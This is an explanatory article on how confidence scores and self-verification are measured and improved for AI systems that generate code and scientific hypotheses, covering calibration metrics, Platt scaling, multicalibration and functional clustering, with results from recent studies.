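# Confidence estimation and self-verification in AI systems that generate scientific hypotheses and code

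## What it means for an AI system to be confident and to check its own work

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Computer code and scientific prose are both text, so the same model can write a program and propose a hypothesis. Researchers increasingly use language models as agents, which work over many steps with tools, for example by running commands and editing files. An agent can produce a program or a testable idea much faster than a person can check whether it is right. Confidence estimation gives each output a number, called a confidence score, meant to express how likely the output is to be correct. In self-verification, a system checks its own output before handing it over. Both are meant to help people decide where to spend their limited time for checking.

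### The loop and its bottleneck

Most research agents run a similar loop in which they propose an idea, write code to test it, run the code, judge the output and revise. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes this loop in physics, where an agent checks the output of a data analysis for problems such as a wrong selection of events, then changes the code and reruns it until the result looks physically sensible. The judging step is critical because it determines when the loop stops, and an analysis can look sensible but still rest on faulty physics or a small bug.

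According to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), an agent can now write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but the scientist may need days or weeks to become convinced that the code is accurate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar problem with hypotheses. Agents have made ideas easy to produce, but testing them is still physical work, limited by how fast cells grow and reactions run. Published systems do little to make checking easier. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

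### Four sources of a confidence score

Token probability is the confidence estimate that takes the least computation. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one, so averaging these over the whole output takes almost no extra work. If three tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, their average is 0.78, and their product, which is the probability of the whole string, is 0.38. The average can hide one doubtful token in a long output. The product shrinks with every added token, so long outputs look doubtful whatever their quality. Both scores measure the probability of a particular wording, so if a correct answer could be phrased in ten ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that the later stages of training, which push a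 model towards answers that people rate highly, tend to distort token probabilities that had matched real frequencies rather well.

To get a model's stated confidence, a user prompts it again after it answers and asks how likely the answer is to be right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to reply with only a probability. This method works even when the provider hides token probabilities. However, the model generates the stated probability as text, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to calculate it.

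Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, combined the two approaches. They showed a model a question together with the model's own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probabilities of the two options. The score goes by the name P(True), and researchers usually normalise it:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

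Without examples in the prompt, the score was typically near 50% and was a poor match for how often the answers were correct. With twenty examples, the match was much better. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, though less so for long answers such as programs.

Agreement between samples requires more computing. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness, and counts how often the answers match. With ten samples, as in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), the formula is simply

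confidence = (number of samples that match the answer) / 10

Matching is easy to define for numerical answers but not for programs and hypotheses, because two quite different texts can be equivalent. Agreement also measures stability, which is only a proxy for correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake in every sample gets a perfect agreement score. Hu and colleagues make this point about samples that are all narrow variations on one flawed line of reasoning.

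### Scores and checks

All four scores come from the model that wrote the answer. They can reveal information the model already has, sometimes a good deal of it, but a gap in that information affects both the answer and the score.

Running a program provides information that comes from the machine executing the code and can directly contradict the model. This information is called an execution signal, and it can be a test result, an error message, an output or a measured score. Ding and colleagues rank checks on an eight-step ladder by how hard they are for the system being checked to influence. Formal proof is at the top, followed by executable tests and then by physical experiments and simulators. Human experts are sixth, and the model's own judgement is last. They rank a model's confidence below an executed test because a passed test establishes that the program behaves as required on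 that input, while a confidence score establishes only that similar outputs were often correct. The score can also stay high without warning on unfamiliar problems.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it unaided, but that the results of running code against tests gave them evidence they could use to make corrections. Current models are much stronger, so the finding about unaided review may no longer hold in general, but the finding about tests does not depend on the strength of the model.

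Much self-verification relies partly on external evidence and partly on the model's own judgment. When an agent writes and runs its own tests, the results come from executing the program, but the same model that wrote the program also chose what to test. If the model misread the task, the program and the tests will probably share the misreading.

### Measuring a score against the truth

Evaluators test confidence scores on outputs whose correctness they can establish, by comparing each output's score with whether it is correct. Let c be an output's confidence score, and let z be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are correct.

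Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches the frequency with which its outputs are correct. If a score is calibrated, about 70% of the outputs that score 70% are correct, and the other 30% are still wrong. Formally, Pr(z = 1 | c = t) = t for every value t, where c is the score and z = 1 means the output is correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, however high or low the scores are overall. A score can have either property without the other.

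The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort the N outputs into groups with similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in group k, accₖ is the share of them that are correct, and confₖ is their average confidence. The best possible ECE is 0. Some researchers divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while others, including Kadavath and colleagues, put an equal number of outputs in each group, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

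For discrimination the standard measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In practice it has a simple reading:

AUROC = Pr(a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with token probability on multiple-choice questions, using small open models. On hard science questions, Qwen-7B's AUROC rose from 0.555 with token probability to 0.886 with P(True). On questions built around popular misconceptions, TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones.

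The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

It reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is convenient for an overall comparison but not much help in finding out what is wrong.

A poor score need not stay poor. Recalibration adjusts raw scores with a function fitted on examples whose correctness is known. The common form, Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers a and b:

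new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·c + b)))

As long as a is positive, the curve preserves the order of the outputs, so it changes calibration without changing AUROC. Using the curve on new outputs assumes that they resemble the examples used to fit it.

A system abstains when it declines to answer a question because its confidence score is below some threshold. Evaluators then consider coverage, the share of questions the system still answers, together with risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. With a useful score, risk falls quickly as coverage shrinks.

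### Two forecasters

Suppose 30 out of 100 programs are correct. Forecaster A gives every program a 30% chance of being correct. Forecaster B gives the correct programs a 90% chance and the wrong ones a 70% chance.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the 30 correct programs | 30% | 90% |
| Score for the 70 wrong programs | 30% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.52 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
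| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.35 |

A has a single group, with confidence and accuracy both at 30%, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. B has two groups. The programs at 90% confidence are all correct, a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy, and the programs at 70% are all wrong, a gap of 0.7. That gives an ECE of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52 and a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.346.

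Forecaster A is useful for planning. A laboratory that orders 100 programs can expect about 30 to work and decide whether that is worth the price, but it can't tell which 30 will work. Forecaster B's average confidence of 76% wrongly suggests that 76 programs will work, but a user who keeps only those rated above 80% gets all 30 correct programs and no incorrect ones.

B is also easy to fix. Given enough programs with known outcomes, Platt scaling moves the 90% up towards 100% and the 70% down towards 0, and both ECE and Brier score drop close to zero. A can't be fixed this way, because any function of a constant is another constant. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful for choosing between outputs. The Brier score can mislead in the same way, since A has the better Brier score here.

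Comparing ECE between models can also mislead, because ECE depends on accuracy as well as on how a model expresses confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and is right with frequency a, so its ECE is |a − q|. If two models give every answer 90% confidence, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4, even though they express confidence identically. In the paper's experiments, models that looked better calibrated on the raw figures often lost that lead when compared at equal accuracy.

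### What can serve as the truth

All of these measures need z, which evaluators of programs mostly get from hidden tests that the system cannot see. A program counts as correct if it passes. These tests usually give a result quickly, and anyone who has them can repeat the check, but a program may pass every test and still fail on an input they don't cover. When that happens often, the measured base rate is too high and an overconfident score looks better than it is.

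A formal proof covers every case. The mathematician, or the model, writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks each step. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with Lean proofs. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) calls this the largest demonstration to date of machine checking for claims that no human had checked by hand. The check does not show whether the formal statement captures the question the mathematician had in mind. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) observes that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to prove things from, so the method does not carry over to them.

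A scientific hypothesis has to be checked by an experiment, an expert's judgment, or a replication, in which someone repeats the work to see whether they get the same result. Any of these can be wrong. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams, who announced in 1924 that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift predicted by general relativity. Both the measurements and the theoretical assumptions were flawed, and decades passed before later experiments corrected the error. Asking an expert costs less than running an experiment, but a persuasive write-up can mislead the expert.

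A computer can run a program, but whether a hypothesis is true depends on facts outside the computer. Cornelio and colleagues define a hypothesis as a testable and falsifiable claim about how variables relate. Sometimes the answer does not exist yet, as in Ding and colleagues' example of an agent that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial nobody has run. Often a hypothesis also can't be scored as simply right or wrong. A computer can confirm that an equation predicts fresh data well, but the equation may still not be the law that produced the data.

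This makes calibration hard to measure. A reliable ECE estimate requires many outputs with known outcomes, and a laboratory that can test five hypotheses a year would take years to collect them. Google DeepMind cites AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as a model that estimates the reliability of each part of a prediction, and considers the same task unsolved for open-ended scientific reasoning.

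### Overconfidence on general tasks

Developers publish little on the subject, and most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. Hu and colleagues reviewed the reports for major model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration measures.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, one of the more careful studies, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their main analyses, meaning they committed to them in advance. They put six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and asked the models to state their confidence. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the results varied widely. GPT-4o was right on 36% of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, with an average confidence of 86%. The reasoning model o3 was right on 98% of reading comprehension questions,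 with an average confidence of only 76%.

The LifeEval test was designed to separate difficulty from subject matter. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, against an actual 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5%, against 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Confidence falls as tasks get harder, but not far enough, so overconfidence is greatest on the hardest tasks. This makes stated confidence harder to rely on for research problems, which tend to be difficult.

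In models trained to reason at length before answering, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 in ordinary chat models. Memory may explain some of this result, since about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of drawing on the life tables themselves. But the hard-easy effect persisted among responses without such signs.

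Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probability for the three models where this was possible. The calibration errors were similar, and slightly lower for stated confidence in most cases, but they warn against reading much into the comparison. Once a model has written out its reasoning and concluded that the answer is C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, so its probability reflects the sentence before it more than the chance that the answer is right.

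## Confidence scores for single generated functions

A computer can run a generated function against hidden tests in seconds, so evaluators can collect thousands of confidence scores with known outcomes. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) established the procedure that later studies follow in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*. They had three models write code, attached several confidence scores to each output, ran the tests and compared the scores with the results. The models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex and the open model CodeGen2-16B, are now obsolete, so the exact figures are only of historical interest. But the raw scores of newer models are still a poor guide to whether their code works.

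### The 2024 baseline

The models attempted three kinds of task. Line completion meant filling in a missing line in each of 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects. Function synthesis meant writing a short Python function from a description, for 164 problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 880 from MBPP. Program repair meant fixing single-line bugs, 120 from the Defects4J collection and 3,000 from ManySStubs4J. Each model gave one answer per problem, generated without randomness, because busy developers typically look only at the first suggestion.

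Spiess and colleagues computed the average token probability, the product of the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and P(True). They judged correctness in two ways, by whether the output was identical to the code a human wrote and, more loosely, by whether it passed the project's tests. GPT-3.5's completions passed the tests 33% of the time and matched exactly 24% of the time, so exact match rejects a good deal of working code. The tests also wrongly failed about 7% of the exact copies, because some results depended on network conditions or on the order in which the tests ran.

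Calibration depended on the standard used to judge whether code was correct. The unadjusted scores were well calibrated only for exact match on line completion. Exact match, like token probability, concerns one particular wording, while passing the tests depends on what the code does.

The figures for GPT-3.5 show how the two token-based scores fail in opposite directions.

| Task and dataset | Share correct | ECE of average | ECE of product |
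|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion, DyPyBench | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Synthesis, HumanEval | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Synthesis, MBPP | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Repair, Defects4J | 19% | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Repair, ManySStubs4J (exact match) | 20% | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The average token probability is high for almost anything the model writes, so its error is small where most programs pass and large where most fail. The product of the token probabilities is usually low, so its error follows the opposite pattern. On MBPP, its error of 0.71 nearly equals the 72% success rate, which means the product was close to zero for most programs, including correct ones. Neither score depended much on whether the program was correct.

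Across all models and tasks, the ECE of these two scores ran from 0.09 to 0.73. P(True) sometimes had a much lower ECE, down to 0.02 for Codex on ManySStubs4J, but mostly because it hovered near the base rate. To detect such cases, Spiess and colleagues used the Brier skill score, which compares a score with a forecaster that always gives the base rate p:

skill = 1 − Brier / (p × (1 − p))

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always giving the base rate, and a negative value is worse. The best raw confidence measure scored about 0.05, which the German weather service treats as the minimum for a useful forecast, and most scored below 0. Average token probability on GPT-3.5's line completions scored −0.87, so a developer would have had much better estimates by assuming the 33% base rate every time.

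### What Platt scaling repaired

Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of that improvement did not make the scores more useful. When a score carries no information about correctness, scaling replaces it with roughly the base rate for every output, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". After scaling, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had a skill between −0.09 and 0.02 on every dataset, where 0 is no better than always predicting the base rate.

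Scaling recovered some information from the token probabilities. On line completion, it raised their skill to between 0.07 and 0.09 for all three models. The highest skill in function synthesis was 0.15, for GPT-3.5's product score on HumanEval, which had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the base-rate forecaster. On program repair, skill never rose above 0.05.

Fitting the curve also requires labelled data from the right kind of task. It could take more than 64 examples before scaling helped, and results kept improving into the hundreds. A curve fitted on one function-synthesis benchmark worked nearly as well on the other, with skill falling from 0.14 to 0.12. When a curve fitted on line completion was applied to function synthesis, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A developer who adopts a coding model for a new kind of work therefore can't rely on the old calibration.

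Spiess and colleagues got their best result on line completion by including five of GPT-3.5's earlier completions in the prompt, each marked right or wrong, before asking about the new one. Five random examples made the skill score worse. When a text search picked the five most similar cases, the skill score was 0.08, and 0.15 after Platt scaling. This method needs a store of past completions with known outcomes, which a company could build by logging test runs.

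### Calibration within groups

Even within one kind of task, a single calibration curve can hide large errors. Suppose a model writes 200 functions in Python and 100 in Rust, and all of them score 80%. If 190 of the Python functions and 50 of the Rust functions work, 240 of the 300 are correct and the score is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is too low for Python, where 95% of the functions work, and too high for Rust, where only 50% do. Multicalibration requires the score to match the success rate within every chosen group as well as overall.

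In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) applied multicalibration to three open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem in three benchmarks, which gave 171,420 outputs. They grouped the outputs by complexity, code length and programming language. Their main method finds the combination of group and confidence range with the largest error, fits a curve like Platt's to the outputs in it, and repeats until the Brier score on separate validation data stops improving.

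The skill scores for Qwen3-Coder show both the persistence of the old problem and the size of the gain:

| Benchmark | Raw | Platt scaling | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (recent Python contest problems) | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| MultiPL-E (simple problems, many languages) | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| McEval (varied problems, 40 languages) | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The gain was largest where the languages differed most. On McEval's Rust problems, the root-mean-square gap between Qwen3-Coder's confidence and its accuracy was about 0.75 for raw scores, 0.50 after Platt scaling and 0.19 after multicalibration. For Python, the gap fell from about 0.25 for raw scores to 0.16 after multicalibration. When Campos and colleagues removed one kind of group at a time, they found that language was the most useful and complexity the least, partly because complex code also tends to be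 long.

A simpler method that only adds a fixed correction for each group did about as well, with skill scores of 0.46, 0.30 and 0.30 on the three benchmarks. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing how often a model succeeds in each language and at each length. This helps a developer decide whether to use the model for Rust, but it helps less with choosing between two Rust functions of similar length and complexity, because both scores receive the same correction and their ranking doesn't change.

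On LiveCodeBench, the skill of GPT-OSS's confidence scores rose from 0.19 with Platt scaling to 0.76 with multicalibration. This result, the most striking in the study, calls for some caution because the model failed mainly by producing no runnable code. Of the outputs that did contain code, 91% were correct. A method that uses code length can easily detect a missing program, but so can a developer. When such outputs were excluded for Qwen3-Coder, the skill with multicalibration fell from the 0.48 in the table to 0.42.

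Unlike Codex, reasoning models write out reasoning before the code, so a confidence score can average over that reasoning too. For Qwen3-Coder, averaging over the entire output gave a raw ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.34 for the code alone and 0.35 for the last 40 tokens.

### How an average misses a one-token bug

Grouping does not help when correctness depends on a single token. One HumanEval problem requires a function that rotates a number's digits by a given shift, or reverses them if the shift is greater than the number of digits. GPT-4o's function was correct except that it used ">=" instead of ">". Rotating 12 by two places should return 12, but the faulty function reverses it to 21.

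Suppose the function has 40 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to the comparison sign and 0.99 to every other token. The table compares this function with two others in which every token has a probability of 0.99.

| Function | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, all at 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.669 | 0.99 |
| 40 tokens, one at 0.50 | 0.978 | 0.338 | 0.50 |
| 200 tokens, all at 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.134 | 0.99 |

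The doubtful token lowers the average by about 0.01, which is too little to notice. It halves the product, but the long function with no doubtful token has an even lower product. Only the minimum identifies the function with the doubtful sign. If the model had given the wrong sign a probability of 0.99, none of the three scores would have revealed the error.

In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on code revision, where the model copies most of the text and makes a few edits. They asked fourteen open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to fix 777 bugs, repair 1,041 security vulnerabilities and act on 900 comments from reviewers. As expected, most token probabilities were high and a few were far lower.

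When Lin and colleagues scored the bug fixes by an average of the token probabilities, the scores of correct and incorrect fixes differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 for most models. With the minimum token probability, they differed by 0.13 to 0.26. After Platt scaling, the plain average took a single value for five of the fourteen models and fell in only two or three of ten confidence ranges for the others. The minimum fell in five to nine ranges, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08. For CodeLlama-70B, the most accurate model on this task, the rescaled averages never exceeded 0.44 when exact match was the standard, so a developer who accepted only fixes rated above 0.7 would have received none. The minimum, with the more local scaling described below, allowed thresholds up to 0.73.

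Ranking improved less than spread. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between score and correctness, the averages reached 0.13 to 0.39 across the models on bug fixes, and the minimum reached 0.26 to 0.45. Some of the collapse therefore came from how Platt scaling works. The curve has to be very steep to separate scores that differ by 0.01, and the standard fitting procedure penalises steep curves.

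For reviewers' comments, the averages ranked the revisions better than the minimum did. A human comment may allow many good fixes, unlike a warning such as "set the Secure attribute to true", so a low token probability can mean that the model had several good options rather than that it made an error. Calibration was also worse on these comments, with the minimum's ECE mostly at 0.14 or above after ordinary Platt scaling. Lin and colleagues improved it with local Platt scaling, which groups past examples with similar code and comments and fits a separate curve to each group. When they counted any net progress towards the human's revision as correct, nine models reached an ECE of 0.10 or less. These figures are a best case because they come from the best settings the researchers found, and they estimate that finding those settings takes 20% to 40% of the new data.

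### Which lines are likely to be wrong

A single confidence score for a whole function doesn't show where an error is likely to be, so a developer who learns that a 60-line function has a 40% chance of being wrong still has to read all 60 lines. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to estimate the probability that each line and each token is right.

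Ordinary tests cannot label individual lines as right or wrong, because a failed test does not show which line caused the failure. Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempt 1,775 programming problems. For each failure, they gave two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, the test results and any available reference solution, and asked for the smallest change that would pass the tests. A line counts as wrong if the smallest successful patch changes it. When the stronger models failed, the researchers compared the code with the reference solution if one existed. They found a patch for 61% of the failures and discarded the rest, so the data probably under-represents the most badly broken programs.

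They then compared several ways of scoring lines. The results for GPT-4o's code were as follows.

| Method | AUROC | Skill, raw | Skill, after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Agreement between repeated samples | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence for each line | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
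| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The minimum token probability was very useful for judging whole revisions but barely informative about individual lines. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results are not exactly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that many low-probability tokens in newly written code are free choices, such as variable names, so a line can contain one without being wrong.

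The best method was a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a language model computes internally. A helper model reads the finished code and produces a long list of these numbers for each token. The probe compresses each list to 32 numbers, takes the largest value in each position across the tokens of a line, and converts the result into a probability that the line will survive unchanged. The helper can be tiny and can be a different model from the one that wrote the code, so a probe also works on code from models whose internal numbers are secret.

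The table's figures come from tests on problems similar to those in the training data. When Gros and Devanbu left a whole dataset out of training and then tested on it, the results were much worse. On RepoCod, which uses functions from popular GitHub projects and is the most realistic of the four datasets, the smaller probe's skill on GPT-4o's code was 0.06 before scaling and 0.08 after. Agreement between samples held up better on unfamiliar data. For now, a probe needs training examples from the kind of project where developers will use it.

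### Whether confidence tracks security

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) tested whether models can detect when they have written code that works as intended but is open to attack. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next to generate 36,000 programs for 100 security-critical Python tasks covering 45 categories of weakness. Each task had functional tests and tests that attempted an attack. A program counted as secure only if it passed all the functional tests and no attack succeeded.

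The researchers asked each model to score its confidence that the code worked and, separately, its confidence that the code was secure. They also measured false trust, which is how often a model gave at least 80% confidence to a program that turned out to be insecure. All three models were often overconfident. Their confidence was less well calibrated on whether the code worked than on whether it was secure, possibly because judging whether code works requires following its execution in detail.

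The comparison between function and security is imperfect. For the security question, the model had to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but any program that failed them was labeled insecure. A model that correctly judged a failing program to be free of vulnerabilities would therefore appear overconfident.

Siddiq and colleagues also recalibrated the scores and sent low-confidence programs back to the model for repair. This removed few vulnerabilities and often broke working code. The models rarely made repairs that required replacing an unsafe function with a safe one, such as swapping Python's pickle format, which can run an attacker's code when it loads a file, for the plain-text format JSON. Assessing security only for programs that passed their functional tests improved calibration on the self-contained tasks, but worsened it in whole repositories, where the code depends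 on other files. High-confidence vulnerable programs also became a greater risk in those repositories.

### What the labels leave out

Every calibration figure for code depends on the standard used to judge correctness. If developers fit a Platt curve to test results, a score of 80% means that about 80% of programs with that score pass those tests. If one in ten of the passing programs is wrong, only about 72% of the programs with that score are correct, and no calibration measure based on the same tests will show the difference.

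Gros and Devanbu used HumanEval+, which has many more tests than the original HumanEval, because the original tests had known gaps. The attack tests of Siddiq and colleagues also fill a gap, since they can reject programs that pass every functional test. But a project's maintainers might reject code for reasons that neither set of tests covers. The review comments that Lin and colleagues collected range from critical defects to concerns about maintainability, which test suites barely measure.

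In Lin and colleagues' vulnerability repairs, success rates depended heavily on how a correct repair was defined. The fourteen models succeeded on 3.7% to 12.0% of cases when a repair had to match the human fix exactly, and on 40.2% to 72.9% when it only had to clear an automatic code scanner's original warning without triggering a new one. The models' ranking also changed. Qwen2.5-72B was the worst by exact match, at 3.7%, but among the best by the scanner, at 70.2%. CodeLlama-70B was the best by exact match but second worst by the scanner.

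The true rate of correct repairs presumably lies between these figures. Exact match counts every valid fix that differs from the human's as wrong, while the scanner never runs the code and could pass a repair that removes the warning by removing a feature. Assigning 50% confidence to every Qwen2.5-72B repair would be 46 points too high when judged by exact match and 20 points too low when judged by the scanner.

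## Running many sampled programs and counting agreement

Functional clustering compares programs by their behaviour, whereas token probabilities depend on their wording. The system generates many programs for one task, runs them all on the same inputs and treats programs with identical outputs as the same answer. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) introduced the method, which needs no reference solution and no access to a model's internal values.

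### From samples to a confidence score

The user chooses the number of programs, the number of test inputs and a threshold. The system then works as follows:

1. It prompts the model repeatedly for a program that solves the task.
2. It prompts the model for test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. It runs every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage.
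4. It groups the programs whose outputs match on all inputs.
5. It takes the largest group's share of the programs as the confidence score. If the share reaches the threshold, it returns any program from that group, and otherwise it abstains.

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model writes ten programs and three inputs. The outputs split the programs 6, 3 and 1:

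| Programs | [1, 2, 3] | [4, 9, 9] | [8, 5, 6, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

The programs in the group of three mistakenly keep duplicates, and the remaining program returns the second-smallest number. The largest group contains six of the ten programs, so the confidence is 60%. The system returns one of those six if the threshold is 50% and abstains if it is 70%. If the model had written only the first input, all ten programs would have formed one group with 100% confidence, so the score depends on how well the inputs expose differences between the programs.

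The method relies on correct programs behaving alike, while faulty ones tend to go wrong in different ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had already used this idea to choose between programs. Their model wrote tests that included expected outputs. They grouped programs that passed the same tests, then scored each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests passed. With the strongest Codex model, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs alone and choosing the largest group reached 55.1%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe leave out the expected outputs because the model may get them wrong, but this comparison suggests that expected outputs can also be useful.

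Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*, built HonestCoder, which compares 20 sampled programs without running them. It averages their similarity in text, syntax, data flow and a model's numerical summary of the code, and shows the code only if the average is high enough. But two programs that differ by one comparison sign look nearly identical on such measures. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, compared five ways of grouping programs and found that grouping by outputs tracked correctness best.

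### Results on LiveCodeBench

For each LiveCodeBench task, Ravuri and Amarasinghe pooled 50 programs from GPT-4o with 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, and GPT-4o wrote the test inputs. A randomly chosen program was wrong about 65% of the time. They report that with a threshold of 0.34, the system answered 36.8% of the tasks, and 2% of those answers were wrong. With a threshold of 0.57, it answered only 15.6% of the tasks but made no errors.

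Much of this drop comes from declining hard tasks, since the 65% covers all tasks while the 2% covers only those with enough agreement. Grouping also helps when no tasks are declined. Returning a program from the largest group solved 50.9% of tasks, compared with 35.1% for a random program.

The 2% probably understates the error rate among returned answers. The researchers excluded seven tasks that accept several different outputs, which left 212. With the strict threshold, the system answered 33 of these without error, and with a middle setting, described as having at most 1% errors, it answered 54. If all 54 had been correct, the strict setting would have included them, so at least one was wrong, and one error in 54 is already nearly 2%. The figures are consistent only if the percentages are shares of all 212 tasks. The 2% setting then allows four errors among about 80 returned answers,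 or roughly 5%.

The error rate of zero is also uncertain. It is based on 33 answers, and a system with a true error rate of 8.7% would make no errors on that many about one time in twenty. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same tasks they used to report the results.

Thresholds also differ between benchmarks. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri, 2025), the master's thesis on the same work, lists thresholds of 0.34 to 0.57 for LiveCodeBench and 0.70 to 0.84 for HumanEval. A group's share is therefore not a calibrated probability that its programs are correct, and a user needs tasks with known outcomes to choose a threshold.

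### Misread prompts

On HumanEval, wrong programs passed the 2% threshold on four tasks, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced all four to misread prompts. One task asks whether the length of the overlap between two intervals is a prime number. The interval from 2 to 3 has length 1 as a distance, but it contains two whole numbers, and only the examples in the prompt showed which meaning was intended. After the researchers added a clarifying sentence to each prompt, the model solved all four tasks with high confidence. But they already knew what each prompt was missing, and a user who sees only a high confidence score has no reason to look for a missing clarification.

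Ravuri and Amarasinghe generally attribute the remaining errors to misreading, but their LiveCodeBench data suggest that many samples can also agree on an unsuitable algorithm. When they removed 14 tasks on which the model had overlooked a constraint, the number of tasks the system could answer without error rose from 33 to 54. When they also removed 17 tasks on which the model had chosen an unsuitable algorithm, the number rose to 78.

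### What the guarantee covers

The paper offers a mathematical guarantee against being misled by a lucky set of samples. Let C be a group's true share, meaning the share it would have among unlimited samples. The probability that its share among n samples reaches a higher threshold τ is at most

exp(−n × D), where D = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))

For example, with τ = 0.6, C = 0.4 and n = 100, D is 0.081 and the bound is about 1 in 3,300. Doubling the number of samples squares the bound, to about 1 in 11 million.

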